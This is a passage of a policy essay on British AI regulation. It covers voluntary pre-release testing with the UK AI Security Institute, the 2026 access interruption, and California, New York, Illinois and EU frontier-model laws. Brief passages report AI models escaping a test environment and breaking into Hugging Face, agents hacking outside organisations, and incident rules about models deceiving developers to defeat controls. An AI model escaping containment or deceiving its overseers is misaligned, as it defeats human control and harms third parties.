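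The main public dispute about these commitments concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Critics found the card sparse, and Google published a fuller report on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the March version as experimental and maintained that a model card was due when the model became generally available. It said it was honouring the commitments and that the institute was among the model's outside testers.

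The critics had the better argument about the purpose of such a report, because the public could already use the model in March and was exposed to any risks it had, whether or not Google called it experimental. It is less clear that Google broke its word, since the commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model and did not define deployment. The letter asked Google to say what it counted as deployment and to commit to a timetable. A law would have had to settle both points before anyone could enforce it. Under a voluntary commitment, Google could interpret the wording itself, and the parliamentarians could object but not compel it to act.

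### Seventeen days in 2026

The most serious failure came in the autumn of 2026, from a cause that Sunak's government had not mentioned. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations without first giving it to the British institute. The model was designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and had relaxed safeguards, so it was the kind the institute would most want to test.

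*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 report, unless Jones was counting only from the first Anthropic model the institute tested. Asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The statement had some basis as far as the wider industry was concerned, because the institute had tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical".

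OpenAI's cooperation was soon in doubt as well. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report.

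The administration then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted nearly six weeks. Access returned too late for the institute to do pre-release testing on any model that was already out.

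Defenders of voluntary cooperation can say that neither company had lost interest in working with Britain. The US government had intervened, and diplomacy seems to have solved the problem faster than Parliament could have passed a bill. A British law might not have prevented the problem either, since the companies would have been caught between two governments. But a power to demand models would have given Britain something to negotiate with, instead of leaving it to wait for the US government to reconsider.

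In October the White House and some leading American developers published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These measures may make the models safer for everyone, but they do not give British officials a right to see a model or be told about an incident.

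The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported in November, had taken evidence from ministers in July, before access broke down. It credited voluntary cooperation with making the institute's "invaluable work" possible and wanted to protect it, but concluded that cooperation did not guarantee pre-release access to models or disclosure of incidents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agreed that the institute could no longer take its access for granted. They suggested that it put more effort into other work, such as helping British firms that check AI systems. That would make the institute more resilient, but would also mean Britain had partly given up on the Bletchley agreement.

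### Who "all relevant parties" are

Sunak's government did not say whom it meant by "all relevant parties", and the seven companies that published policies in 2023 soon became a poor guide to who those parties were. The seven did not include xAI, which later carried out the largest known training run. One of them, Inflection, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

The companies that matter most here are those that never agreed to cooperate, such as DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments. The AI Security Institute can still test models whose weights anyone can download, though usually only after the developer has published them. It tested the cyber skills of two such models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute put the gap at six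 to ten months through most of 2025. If a company keeps its weights private and does not cooperate, the institute can test only what ordinary customers can use.

As that gap narrows, more companies come close to matching the most advanced models, a market change the government worried about in 2024.

Satisfying the government's phrase would take a record for each company whose models met its definition, covering every major release:

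- whether the institute asked for the model, and when it received it;
- how long it had, and whether it could test a version without safeguards;
- which serious faults it found, and what the company did about them before release;
- which incidents the company reported afterwards;
- the reason for any refusal, including an instruction from another government.

The institute could withhold technical details that would help attackers and publish the rest some months later. Instead, ministers have given totals, such as 16 models in a year, and the institute has published reports on selected models. The totals don't show whether every relevant company took part, and a report on one company's model isn't evidence about another company's.

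The government's wording allowed for some lapses, because it required "sufficient" confidence, not certainty. A minister could overlook a small company that missed a deadline, or a model card that came three weeks late. Mythos 5.1 is much harder to overlook, because it was Anthropic's most powerful model and Anthropic was one of the institute's closest partners. By September 2026 at the latest, a government applying the 2024 test honestly would have had to say it was no longer confident in all relevant parties.

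## Whether narrow rules could be written without undue cost

Losing confidence in voluntary cooperation would have met only one of the five conditions. Sunak's government also wanted to identify targeted interventions first and be confident that they would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. In February 2024, it had almost no foreign laws to learn from. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the EU had all passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models.

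### Four laws for a few companies

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including compute used for any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and use the same compute and revenue tests.

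The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, gives developers one way to comply. The EU column of the table includes the code's more detailed terms.

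| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | As California | As California, with the framework from 2028, plus an audit report | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
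| What they test | What their own framework promises | As California | As California | Dangerous capabilities, including by adversarial testing |
| When they report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who checks | State emergency office and attorney general | New office in the financial regulator, and attorney general | Independent auditor from 2028, state emergency agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
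| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Legislators have evidently managed to single out a small group. In a statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon cover many more.

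The American revenue test also offers an answer to the Box 5 question about barriers to market entry. A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. But the three states' civil penalties apply only to companies above the revenue line, so these duties have little force for a start-up.

Narrow rules leave some capable models out. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, is below a tenth of the states' threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the Act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

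### Transparency, testing and accountability

All four laws require transparency. In the three states, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

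None of the state laws requires developers to disclose their training data. Such disclosure was the British government's only example of transparency. Article 53 of the EU AI Act does require it. Pinsent Masons reports that developers must list the websites that supplied the most data. A newspaper might learn from the list that a developer had used its site.

Only the EU directly requires testing, the least often enacted of the three ideas. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Under the code, a developer fully assesses the risks before release and releases the model only if it judges them acceptable with a margin for error. It sends the AI Office a report with the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If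 no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify that.

The code also provides for outside testing after release. With some exceptions, developers give independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The British government's 2023 guide had recommended something very similar.

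The American states approach testing indirectly. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside testers, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The companies write the standard and the state enforces it, which partly addresses the British government's worry that it knew too little to write good rules. But a company can limit its obligations by promising little, and it can later weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

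Accountability duties vary more. All three states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. The EU code has developers assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company. One accepted way is to give a board committee oversight and appoint a senior risk officer who does not also run research or products.

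Illinois goes furthest among the states. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and the company publishes the report with redactions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this "independent verification" with the self-reporting in other laws. But the auditor does not have to test the model, and a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

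None of the four laws bans open release or requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. These places therefore have not tried permits or licences, the strictest ideas the British government floated. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

### The cost so far

It is too early to measure what these laws cost. California's has been in force for 11 months, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect.

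The American laws probably add little to the largest companies' costs. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, and the state's law lets a company meet its reporting duty in the model card or system card it would publish anyway. A safety framework published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law changed a company's behaviour.

Costs could rise if every state writes different rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds a common regulatory model. The second description fits these three laws better because their definitions are nearly identical, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

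The EU's duties are heavier. The code recognises that assessing and reducing these risks merits "significant investment of time and resources". Even so, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The signatures suggest that most of the leading developers would rather accept a testing duty than leave a large market. They do not show that the duties are cheap, because a company that refuses to sign must prove its compliance in another way, and the Commission says that signatories will have less paperwork.

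California's law and the EU's have not stopped releases either. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in September 2026, when both laws were in force. It is harder to tell whether Europeans receive models late or in a reduced form. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined that month to say which versions were available in the EU. Even a list of late releases would not show whether the AI Act was responsible unless the companies gave their reasons, because a launch can be delayed for many other causes.

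Enforcing rules also costs governments money. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. Britain has already paid part of this cost by staffing the AI Security Institute. The lead drafters of the EU code's safety chapter, who remarked that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce", cited it as an example of how to recruit experts.

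### Rules that needed early changes

Donelan had warned that a law could be out of date by the time it passed. New York rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that much of the original text was replaced with California's. The rewrite was a political bargain, so it is weak evidence that the technology had made the law out of date.

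The EU also made early changes, but to different rules. It postponed its requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its powers over the developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule. So far, the narrower part of the Act has been easier to bring into force than the broader part. This supports the kind of rules the British government was considering.

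California's definition of a critical safety incident is the better example of a rule that dated quickly. It covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if death or injury results. It also covers other harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model if the deception was meant to defeat the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. The developer would probably not have had to report such a break-in unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived the developer in this way. New York and Illinois copied the definition.

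Legislators have tried to make later corrections easier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update who and what the law covers, though not what counts as an incident. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further by allowing the state's new office to consider additional reporting requirements through regulations. A British law could do the same through secondary legislation, so ministers would not need a new Act each time an unexpected kind of incident occurred.

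### Whether the laws reduce risk

A sceptic could still argue that a well-drafted law may leave the world no safer, and the incidents of 2026 support that view. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

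The Commission could not yet enforce the duties when that happened. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models posed systemic risk. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The doubt may arise because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market.

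The investigation shows that a legal duty lets officials demand answers, a power the British institute lacks, but it does not show that any model is safer. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with companies as officials' "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if the talks are not enough. In ordinary cases, European supervision may therefore look rather like the British system.

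The American fines are also small. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is trivial. The EU's percentage fine grows with the company. Nobody yet knows whether either kind of fine deters companies, and a fair test would need several years of incident reports that outsiders could compare. California is due to publish anonymised summaries of its incident reports from January 2027.

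On this evidence, Sunak's government could have identified its targeted interventions by the end of 2026 and been fairly confident that a light law would not unduly burden the largest developers. But it could not have been confident that such a law would significantly reduce risk, which the same condition also required.

### British leverage over foreign developers

Britain has less power over these companies than California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters, or the EU, which has a much larger market. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the other companies Britain would want to regulate could stay out of the country at modest cost. This is why the business secretary fears losing access to frontier models.

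New York and Illinois, which both have far fewer people than Britain, suggest that a government can write rules for developers even if most of them are based elsewhere. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe before they offer a model there, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Britain could use both methods. The comparison with the two states is imperfect, though, because an American company would find it much harder to cut off part of its home market than to delay a launch in Britain.

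Britain's leverage therefore depends on how much it asks for. If it copied California's publication duties, developers would have almost no extra work and little reason to leave. But Britain would gain little, because its officials can already read what the companies publish for California.

The confidential reports would be more useful. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and must also report critical incidents. The state may share incident reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but the Act does not mention foreign governments. A British law could require companies to send the same documents to the AI Security Institute, which would cost them little because they would already have written them.

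Requiring access to unreleased models would demand much more of companies, and the business secretary's objection is strongest here. The Commission has been able to request access to models for evaluation since August 2026. If companies respond by keeping their best models out of the EU, they will probably respond to a British requirement in the same way. If they comply, Britain will have a useful precedent, though companies may accept stricter demands to sell in the EU than to sell in Britain.
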